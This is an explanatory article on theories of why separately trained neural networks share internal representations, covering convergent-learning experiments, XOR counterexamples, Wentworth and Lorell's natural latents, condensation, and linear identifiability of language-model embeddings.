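# Theoretical reasons why independently trained neural networks might share representations

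## What it means for two networks to share a representation or a circuit

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit the data. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights. Even so, researchers often find neurons that respond to the same patterns in both networks, or whole layers that match after a rotation or a stretch. Several lines of theory offer reasons to expect this, from arguments about the information that any good predictor must contain to theorems under which a network's function determines its weights.

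These theories do not all explain the same kind of internal similarity between networks. Two networks might hold the same information in different arrangements, or hold it in the same arrangement but reach it by different steps. A theory can therefore predict that the activations of two networks match after a change of coordinates without predicting whether the networks compute their answers in the same way.

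### The parts of a network

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each result is the activation of one neuron, or unit. The full list of a layer's activations for a given input is called its activation vector, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input.

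A vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, so researchers can compare networks geometrically. A linear map multiplies every vector by one fixed matrix. It can rotate, stretch or flatten the space but not bend it. An invertible linear map loses no information, because a second matrix can undo it. A rotation also preserves every distance and angle. A subspace is a flat part of a space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane. If a linear map matches a subspace of one network's activation space to a subspace of another's, the two networks have a shared subspace.

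A feature direction is a direction in activation space that encodes one property of the input. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A feature direction can align with a single neuron, but it doesn't have to. A network can also have more feature directions than dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A d-dimensional space can hold only d perpendicular directions, but it can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced an example in the image classifier InceptionV1. One of its neurons detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

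In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later components read from that sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes. Rotating the stream therefore leaves the computation unchanged, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it are adjusted to match. Inside a relu layer the axes matter, because relu acts on each one separately. A neuron-by-neuron comparison of two networks can therefore make sense in a relu layer, but a comparison of residual streams has to allow at least for a rotation.

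A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a computation in one network. In transformers, it often includes attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. An algorithm is the sequence of operations and intermediate quantities a network uses to turn input into output, regardless of which components carry it out. Two different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, just as two computers can run the same sorting procedure.

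### Where the question came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier modelled on AlexNet, each from a different random starting point. All four reached nearly the same validation accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether they had also learned the same features, the team first looked for pairs of neurons, one from each of two networks, whose activations were correlated. In the first layer, 17% of the neurons in one network had no partner in the other with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

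A neuron with no single match in another network may still represent a feature that both networks learned, since one network might use six neurons for what the other does with five. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that favoured sums with few terms. In the first layer, about five terms were enough on average. They concluded that the networks learn common subspaces but span them with different individual neurons. The evidence is much weaker for the deeper layers, where the weighted sums predicted poorly even without the penalty, and the team could not fully explain why.

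Five years later Olah and colleagues made a bolder claim, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this universality and labelled it speculative. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that they had found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different architectures, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They also explained that correlated neurons would not settle the matter, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would have better evidence if they characterised features one by one, found them in many models, and then showed that the same pattern of weights connects them over several layers.

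Explaining even a small part of one model takes a great deal of labour, so it matters whether circuits recur across models. If they do, researchers could build and reuse what Olah and colleagues imagined as a "periodic table of visual features". Otherwise, they would have to choose a few important models and hope that nobody replaces them every year. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about current work, that even a complete account of one model may not carry over to others. They discuss it alongside the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on similar tasks approach one canonical representation.

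### Six kinds of sameness

Claims that two networks are "the same inside" differ in how much they assert and in what it would take to establish them. From roughly the least demanding to the most, two networks may have:

1. The same predictions. They give the same output for every input. Running both on the same inputs tests this, with no need to look inside.
2. The same information. Some rule, however complicated, recovers each network's activation vector from the other's. The test is to train a flexible nonlinear predictor in both directions and try it on fresh inputs.
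3. The same geometry. A single linear map, or in the stricter version a rotation, carries one network's vectors onto the other's. Researchers fit the best such map and measure the error that remains.
4. The same feature directions. The map that aligns the two spaces also takes the direction for a given property in one network to the direction for that property in the other. To check this, a researcher finds the two directions separately, carries one across, adds it to the other network's activations, and sees whether the output shifts as it should.
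5. The same algorithm. Both networks compute the same intermediate quantities by the same operations. This calls for interventions. A researcher runs a network on one input, overwrites the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate quantity with those from a run on another input, and compares the new output with the one that the algorithm gives after the same swap. The share of agreement is the interchange intervention accuracy.
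6. The same circuit. Corresponding components do corresponding jobs through corresponding weights. The evidence would be a matching of neurons or heads, similar weights between the matched parts, and the same damage when a researcher deletes a part from one network and its partner from the other.

Existing measures mostly address the upper part of this list. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) divides them into functional measures, which compare outputs, and representational measures, which compare intermediate activations, and calls each a partial view. High scores on both don't show that two networks use the same algorithm, because a layer can contain a quantity that later layers don't use.

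The meaning of "corresponding" in the last entry is unsettled. Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 3 in one model to do the same thing as head 3 in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which components might correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they emerge in training, which other components they work with, and the region of weight space or activation space they occupy. On this account, corresponding components must at least share a function, but they can differ in the other four respects.

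### Two networks that compute XOR

The function XOR, "exclusive or", takes two binary inputs a and b and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Here are two networks that compute it, each with one hidden layer of two relu units:

- Network A: relu(a + b) − 2 relu(a + b − 1)
- Network B: relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

| Input (a, b) | Hidden vector in A | Hidden vector in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
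| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network A counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two of them. Network B tests whether a exceeds b, tests whether b exceeds a, and adds the results. Their outputs agree on every input, but their hidden layers differ. A's hidden layer maps the inputs 10 and 01 to the same vector, (1, 0), while B's maps them to (1, 0) and (0, 1). B's hidden layer maps 00 and 11 to the same vector, (0, 0), while A's maps them to (0, 0) and (2, 1). So no function, linear or not, maps either hidden layer to the other. If the output counts as the final representation, two networks can therefore have identical final representations but different circuits.

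Similarity scores for the hidden layers would be confusing. With the four inputs equally likely, each hidden layer holds 1.5 bits of information about the input, and the two layers share exactly one bit, the answer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for the weighted sums of units that agree best between two networks. It finds that A's first unit minus twice its second has a correlation of 1 with the sum of B's two units. The correlation for the remaining dimension is 0. A researcher could truthfully report a shared subspace or an average similarity of one half, but neither report would show that the networks work differently.

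An intervention reveals the difference. Setting the second hidden unit to zero in each network makes A return 2 on input 11 and B return 0 on input 01, while both remain right on their other three inputs. Pairing the units the other way round does not make the networks match, because zeroing A's first unit makes three answers wrong and zeroing either of B's units makes only one wrong.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that two models of the same task must both preserve the information the task needs, but may discard different parts of the rest. Of the two XOR networks, A discards which input was the 1, and B discards whether two equal inputs were zeros or ones. Only reconstructing the whole input leaves nothing to discard, and agreement on that task guarantees agreement on every task that depends on the input alone. This is one reason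 to expect more agreement between networks trained on a broad task than between networks trained on XOR.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden vectors of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the function it computes. Such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden vector, then multiplies that by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁, but it can rotate or stretch the hidden vectors. The hidden layer may also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, provided that the output weights cancel them. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly.

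The freedom shrinks if the network must minimize its total squared weights, because the hidden vectors are then unique up to a rotation or reflection. The task also determines the representations of networks that must tolerate noise in their weights, but not of those that must only tolerate noisy inputs. So if two trained linear networks match up to a rotation, something besides their common function, such as a pressure towards small weights, must help explain the match.

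Two networks can also share a representation but compute different functions. If network A keeps its hidden layer but its output weights change from 1 and −2 to 1 and −1, it computes OR instead of XOR. The same algorithm can also run on different circuits. Duplicating each of A's hidden units and halving the output weights gives the same calculation on four units instead of two. The list of six is therefore only in rough order, and an entry does not always include the ones above it. Barez and colleagues use the opposite order for part of it. They call convergence on the same algorithms "weak" universality and convergence on the same representations "strong", since one algorithm can run on many different encodings. That makes sense if "representations" means a canonical form throughout the network. A match at one layer, up to a linear map, is a much weaker condition and implies little about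 the steps before it.

### Testing for a common algorithm

Showing that two networks run the same algorithm is harder than showing that they run different ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and an average of 536 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When they used interchange interventions to test two incompatible algorithms, both scored perfectly. Since one network can pass this test for both algorithms, two networks that pass it for the same algorithm may still have little in common.

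In these experiments, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, though only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the circuits of a large model to see which effect is stronger there. Concluding that two networks differ is safer. Network B, for example, relies on the quantity "a but not b", which no reading of network A's hidden layer could recover, because that layer has the same vector for 10 and 01.

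Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no causal part in the task, so each variant should still run the same algorithm as the original. Then they measure, up to linear maps, whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 1 if, over many variants, each is closer equally often, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

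To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 variants of each. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorters and counters, so it clearly separated the two kinds of algorithm. Applying the method to a trained model first requires a circuit analysis to identify which components are safe to alter, and any error in that analysis carries over into the score. Sun and Toneva hope researchers can use the method to study a small model in place of a large one, which would save a great deal of work when both run the same algorithm.

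## Natural latents: when two good predictors must hold the same information

Each of the two XOR networks discards information about the input that the other keeps. The theory of natural latents tries to identify the information that any two good predictors of the same data must both hold.

The theory grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as low-dimensional summaries that are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on. Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims: for most physical systems, everything about the system that matters far away fits in a much smaller summary; people use these summaries in everyday thought and language; and many other kinds of mind would learn roughly the same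 ones.

In a spinning gear, for example, anyone who measures the atoms in one small patch and knows its distance from the axle can work out how fast the whole gear turns. The thermal jitter of a single atom, however, can't be inferred from other patches. Predicting how the gear affects the rest of a machine requires the speed but not the jitter, so a human and a neural network have the same reason to summarize the gear by its speed.

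Identical predictions don't guarantee similar internals, which is a problem for any claim of this kind. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and looks for conditions under which some of the internal structure has to match anyway.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that isn't observed directly but explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice wants to know when her latent must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

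A latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given M:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M)

For example, if a die has an unknown bias, a run of sixes makes further sixes more likely, because it suggests that the die is loaded. Once someone knows the exact bias, earlier rolls don't help them predict later ones. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators.

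A variable R is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which is redundant insofar as any small patch of the bike reveals it. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a natural latent.

Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Take the bike's colour as the redundant variable, and suppose that knowing the mediator M still left both red and blue possible. Then X₁ could indicate either colour, and so could X₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, there would be some chance that X₁ indicated red while X₂ indicated blue. But this is impossible, because the colour is redundant and so X₁ and X₂ always agree on it. M must therefore determine the colour.

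### The guarantee, and why it needs a natural latent

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so by the theorem it determines hers. This is true however strange Bob's concepts are, as long as he agrees with Alice about the observables and his latent fully explains the connection between those observables.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use, then hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, nothing in it is left to vary with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which satisfies the redundancy condition.

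The converse depends on Alice knowing nothing else about Bob. People who compare two neural networks usually know more, such as the architecture and the training method, which may rule out a Bob who memorises X₁. Two networks could then share latents that aren't natural. So the converse limits what agreement and mediation can guarantee on their own, but it doesn't settle what networks share in practice.

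The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Bob's latent must contain the information in Alice's natural latent, but it may contain much more, for example if he uses the whole of X₁. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in that every other mediator contains its information, and also the largest redundant variable.

### A gas and a coin

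Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example. The observables are the detailed molecular states of two chunks of gas, some distance apart, in a closed container at equilibrium. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is close to redundant. Chaos scrambles the remaining detail, so the two chunks are roughly independent given the temperature. Any model that fully explains how the chunks are related must then contain the temperature in some form. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, extends the idea to everyday categories. The general properties of dogs would be a natural latent between individual dogs, separate from the details of any one dog.

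In the gas example neither condition holds exactly, so the theorem must allow for error. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. An unseen fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and the redundancy condition by at most ε₂ bits for each observable, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

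They give an example with a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always has the same median. Before any flips, Carol has one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median. After seeing the second batch, she has 0.058 bits left on average, nearly all of it from cases where the coin is close to fair.

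By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This counts the redundancy error twice, but the first batch determines its own median exactly, so counting the error once is enough and reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. Even this bound is somewhat loose, since the median's remaining uncertainty, calculated directly and averaged over all biases, is about 0.04 bits.

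The median isn't itself a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If Carol knows only that both batches had more heads than tails, learning that the first had 950 heads still gives her reason to expect far more than 501 in the second.

### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. For example, if two cards always have the same colour but independently chosen numbers, their colour is an exact natural latent.

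Even a little noise can rule out an exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 90% of the time. Only constant functions of X₁ and X₂ always match, and a constant doesn't explain why the variables agree. Alice might explain the agreement with a hidden bit, treating X₁ and X₂ as independent noisy copies that are each wrong about 5.3% of the time. Bob might use X₁ itself as the latent. X₁ and X₂ are exactly independent given either latent, and both models make identical predictions, but someone who knows Bob's latent still has about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

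More data can solve this problem. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, and so do another 500. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones. The natural latent is still approximate, because no finite number of rolls determines the bias exactly, and they expect the same to be true in most interesting cases.

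Wentworth's earlier theorems were about infinite limits, and critics of his programme objected in 2023 that useful abstractions apply at finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters across a room, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. The error bounds of 2025 largely meet this objection. Wentworth and Lorell also first used a looser definition, in which the observables determine the latent only probabilistically. They explain in a note introducing *Natural Latents* that this definition gave weaker guarantees, but they have since proved that whenever such a latent exists, a deterministic one does too.

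### Does a trained network contain a mediator?

The theorem assumes that Bob's explicit latent variable mediates. To apply the theorem to a neural network, which has only activations, someone has to find a mediator among them.

A mediator is easy to identify in a network that reads X₁, compresses it into one vector, and predicts X₂ from that vector alone. Under the network's own predictions, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the vector, so the vector is a mediator. If two such networks both predict X₂ correctly, and a natural latent exists, both vectors must contain it.

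Transformer language models don't have such a bottleneck. When a model generates the tenth sentence of a text, its attention heads can use the activations at every word of the first nine. Its last-layer vector does mediate between the text so far and the next word, but a single word seldom reveals much about the text before it, so a natural latent between the two would contain little. For a longer continuation, the obvious mediator is the activations at all the earlier words, which may well contain enough to reconstruct the text. If so, the model is like a Bob who uses X₁ as his latent. The activations satisfy the theorem, but so would a verbatim copy of the text, which isn't an abstraction.

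Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect more from real systems. A system with limited bandwidth somewhere between input and prediction should tend to keep the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend too much on any single input should tend to track what many inputs have in common. Both reasons are plausible for neural networks, which have limited width and often must handle incomplete inputs, but they are intuitions and not part of the theorem.

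The 2025 paper doesn't test them on trained networks. It cites other people's evidence that networks converge, including the merging of different models' weights. The 2023 critics had complained that the programme lacked major experiments, although it began as a plan for empirical tests. Wentworth replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he was more interested in finding the right theory quickly than in building a defensible case for it.

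### Who divides the world into X₁ and X₂?

Alice and Bob must agree on how to split their data into observables, and the split can determine whether they share anything. Suppose two particles of equal mass sit on a line. Their centre of mass is at +10 or −10, and the gap between them varies independently from −1 to 1. If the observables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side of zero both particles are on. If the same particles are described by their centre of mass and the gap, the observables are independent, and only a constant is a natural latent.

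Wentworth replies that physics supplies a preferred split. Influences travel locally, so he thinks it makes sense to treat separate patches of space as separate variables, and little sense to combine the states of distant patches into one. The critics answered that describing a group of particles by its centre of mass and their distances from it is quite ordinary. Locality helps with photographs, whose pixels have a spatial arrangement, and with text, which has an order. It narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since a researcher can still divide a text into earlier and later halves, alternate paragraphs or single words, and each division has its own natural latent. The possible splits are the same for two networks trained on the same text, so this problem is milder for them than for two arbitrary minds.

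### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that holds shared information, but most data has structure at several levels. To handle this, the mathematician Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) gives each latent a list of the observables it helps to explain.

In his review *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks keep their answers in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text in total as possible. Differential equations are useful for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If they were copied into the notebooks for both subjects, a clerk would fetch the same material twice whenever a visitor asked about both, so it is better to give them a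 notebook of their own.

In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables, and each is scored by its entropy given the more general latents. For any set of observables, the total score can't be lower than their joint entropy. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every set. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that this requires any single observable to determine every latent that contributes to both it and other observables, which is redundancy again.

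In a perfect condensation of data, each latent forms a bundle with all the more general latents above it. If two models are both perfect condensations of the same data, each bundle in one must be a function of the corresponding bundle in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, in which only one latent is shared.

They also compared several ways of modelling 36 points that fall into four clusters, with the clusters arranged in two groups. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape came close to the minimum cost on most sets of points. An autoregressive model, which predicts each point from all the previous ones, did badly on most sets, as did a model that turns one random vector into all 36 points at once. Most language models are autoregressive, but the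 comparison covers only the variables explicitly defined in each model. A network trained to predict the next point could still compute the cluster centres in its hidden layers.

Real data will rarely allow a perfect condensation. Eisenstat's more general result, the objectivity theorem, allows for imperfect ones by comparing a latent in one model with a somewhat larger group of latents in the other. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) shows how loose the match can become, using a walk that moves up or down at random at each moment. The parts of the path before and after a cut are independent given the position at the cut. One can cut each part again, and so on, using the positions at the cuts as latents. Every choice of cuts explains the dependence exactly, but two people who cut in different places will have different latents. Each latent in one scheme is fairly predictable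 from a few in the other, though there is no one-to-one match. Eisenstat is still looking for less artificial examples in which the match is close.

### Information without an encoding

The theorems guarantee that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but that function may be very complicated. The critics of 2023 illustrated the problem with a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader. Two networks related this way would hold the same information in the theorems' sense, but a researcher who trained a predictor to translate between them would probably find nothing. Wentworth accepted the objection and said that he now worked mainly on how abstractions are encoded. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) attributes the same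 limitation to information theory in general, which can characterise what a representation preserves but largely not how it is organised.

Even encodings that are easy to read can differ in ways that matter for comparing networks. One network that models a gas might encode temperature as distance along a straight line in its activations, and another as an angle around a circle. A simple rule translates between them, but no linear map does so over the full circle. Adding a fixed vector to the activations would raise the encoded temperature in the first network but push the activations off the circle in the second. The networks could also have computed the temperature differently, one by averaging the energies of molecules and the other by estimating the pressure on a wall. Both networks would satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Stronger conclusions require assumptions about the form of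 the network, such as those under which identical next-word predictions determine the last-layer vectors up to a linear map.

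## Linear identifiability: identical next-token predictions and the last layer

Language models predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Almost all of them use the same formula to turn their last layer into probabilities, and this formula limits how differently two models can arrange the same information. Suppose two models have last layers with the same number of dimensions, and their probabilities for every possible next token match in every context. Then, under a fairly mild condition, a single invertible linear map converts one model's last-layer vectors into the other's.

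Two teams proved versions of this. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, studied models that give the probability of an input, such as an image, under a given condition. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and most image classifiers. Both teams drew on independent component analysis, the problem of recovering separate sources, such as voices in a room, from recordings that mix them. In that field, a quantity is identifiable if the observed probabilities determine it up to a stated set of changes, which here are invertible linear maps.

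### From the last layer to a probability

Let f(x) be the last-layer vector that a model computes for a context x, called the embedding. For each possible next token y, the model also stores a vector g(y), the unembedding. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

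p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y)) over every token y in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's logit. These models fit the same formula if one appends a 1 to f(x) and the token's bias to g(y).

Two kinds of change leave every prediction the same, and the theorem shows that, under its condition, there are no others. The first is to multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and adjust the unembeddings to compensate, a freedom that Braun and colleagues used in linear networks. The second is to add the same vector c to every unembedding. This adds f(x)·c to every logit in a context, which cancels when we divide by Z(x).

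### The proof

Take two models of width d, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that give identical probabilities.

1. Choose any token y₀ as a pivot. The logarithm of p(y | x) is f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x). Subtracting the same expression for y₀ removes Z(x) and leaves log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·u(y), where u(y) = g(y) − g(y₀).
2. The left side of this equation contains only probabilities, so it is the same for both models. Therefore f(x)·u(y) = f′(x)·u′(y) for every context and token.
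3. Choose d tokens besides the pivot, and stack their differences u(y) as the rows of a square matrix U. Do the same for the second model to get U′. The d equations become one: U f(x) = U′ f′(x).
4. If U has an inverse, multiply both sides by it. The result is f(x) = A f′(x), with A = U⁻¹U′.

The matrix A is the same for every context, because it is built from unembeddings alone.

The fourth step needs d tokens whose unembedding differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is half of the diversity condition. The other half requires the embeddings f(x) to span all d dimensions, meaning that every point in the space is a weighted sum of them. Since each f(x) equals A times some vector, every point in the space does too, so the square matrix A has an inverse.

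The relation for the unembedding differences follows by substitution. Replacing f(x) with A f′(x) in the second step gives f′(x)·Aᵀu(y) = f′(x)·u′(y), where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The vectors f′(x) also span the space, so u′(y) = Aᵀu(y). Adding the same vector to every unembedding changes no prediction, so a linear relation can't hold in general for the unembeddings themselves, although Roeder and colleagues state one. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) states the relation for the differences and requires only one of the two models to meet the diversity condition.

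Together, the first and fourth steps show that the embedding f(x) equals U⁻¹ times a list of d log-ratios of probabilities. Anyone who knows the unembeddings can therefore compute a model's last-layer vector from its output probabilities. Since this vector is a linear function of the log-ratios, it is much less surprising that two models with the same predictions share it up to a linear transformation.

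### A right angle that becomes 45 degrees

Suppose a model of width 2 has only three tokens, "fish", "cat" and "dog", with "fish" as the pivot. A second model makes the same prediction for the context "I fed the" with different vectors:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the context | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| "cat" minus "fish" | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| "dog" minus "fish" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
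| Logit of "cat", relative to "fish" | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of "dog", relative to "fish" | 2 | 2 |

Both models give "fish" a probability of 9%, "cat" 24% and "dog" 67%. The first model's matrix U has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it leaves vectors unchanged, and A equals U′, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the second model's embedding by A gives (2 × 0.5, 0.5 + 1.5) = (1, 2), which is the first model's embedding.

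The two unembedding differences are at a right angle in the first model but 45 degrees apart in the second. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two directions agree, is 0 in the first model and about 0.71 in the second. The angle between embeddings can also change. If the first model represents another context as (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), the second model must represent it as (1, −2), and the two contexts' embeddings are then 135 degrees apart in the second model.

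Identical predictions therefore don't fix angles, lengths or which of several contexts lies nearest to a given one. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) makes the same point, that next-token prediction determines the embeddings at best up to an invertible linear map, not up to a rotation. A researcher who compares two models by cosine similarities could find them quite different even when a linear map matches them perfectly and CCA would give them a score of 1. But under such a map, points on a line stay on a line, parallel lines stay parallel, and a flat boundary that separates two groups of contexts in one model has a flat counterpart in the other.

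Khemakhem and colleagues showed that extra assumptions can reduce this freedom. In their models the normalizing sum depends on the condition y instead of the input x, so comparing two conditions leaves a constant. Their basic result therefore relates equivalent models by a linear map plus a fixed shift. If the entries of f(x) are also never negative, and every combination of non-negative values occurs for some input, then the map can't mix entries, because mixing would either produce negative values or leave part of the non-negative region uncovered. The map can only reorder, rescale and shift the entries, so each neuron in one model's last layer corresponds to a single neuron in the other's. This one-to-one match doesn't carry over to ordinary language models, because their last-layer vectors contain negative numbers.

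### When the diversity condition holds

The unembedding differences can span d dimensions only if there are at least d + 1 tokens, one of which is the pivot. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a width in the thousands at most. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the differences span d dimensions, since 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues argue that such an exact coincidence has probability zero in a network whose weights start out random. That seems right, but training might still produce unembeddings that almost lie in a lower-dimensional space. U would then have an inverse with very large entries, so tiny differences between two models' predictions could correspond to large differences between their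 embeddings.

Image classifiers are more likely to fail this condition. A classifier with ten classes has at most nine linearly independent unembedding differences, so it can't meet the condition if its last layer has hundreds of dimensions, as is common.

Marconato and colleagues give a small example of how linear identifiability can fail. Three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their differences from the first are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every logit and doesn't affect the probabilities. A second model can add a cosine wave to that coordinate and still make identical predictions, but no linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

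### Models of different widths

The 2020 theorem compares only models of equal width, which excludes most pairs of language models in use. Marconato and colleagues removed this restriction and the diversity condition, but their conclusion is weaker.

Predictions depend on an embedding only through its dot products with the unembedding differences, so any part of the embedding perpendicular to all of those differences has no effect on the predictions. Likewise, any part of an unembedding difference perpendicular to all the embeddings has no effect.

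To isolate the parts that matter, let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Projecting G onto F, as if casting its shadow perpendicularly, gives a subspace M of F. Projecting F onto G gives a subspace N of G. M and N always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. Their theorem is that two models make identical predictions if and only if:

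- they have the same effective complexity, and
- invertible linear maps relate their embeddings, projected onto M, and their unembedding differences, projected onto N, in such a way that the two maps compensate for each other.

They call this relation extended linear equivalence.

More simply, effective complexity is the rank of a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the log-ratio from the first step of the proof. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The table depends only on the model's predictions, so two models that predict identically must have the same effective complexity, however wide they are.

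For example, suppose a model has width 3, its embeddings span the first and second axes, and its unembedding differences span the first and third. Only the first axis affects the predictions, so the effective complexity is 1. The second coordinate of an embedding could be the number of letters in the context, or random noise fixed for each context, at any scale, without changing the predictions. The third coordinate of the unembedding differences is also unconstrained by the predictions.

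When a model meets the diversity condition, M and N fill the whole space and its effective complexity equals its width. Two models of different widths that make identical predictions therefore can't both meet the condition. If one had a width of 768 and the other of 1,600, at least 832 dimensions of the wider model's last layer would have no effect on its predictions. In that case, the theorem guarantees a shared subspace but doesn't constrain the rest of the wider model's last layer.

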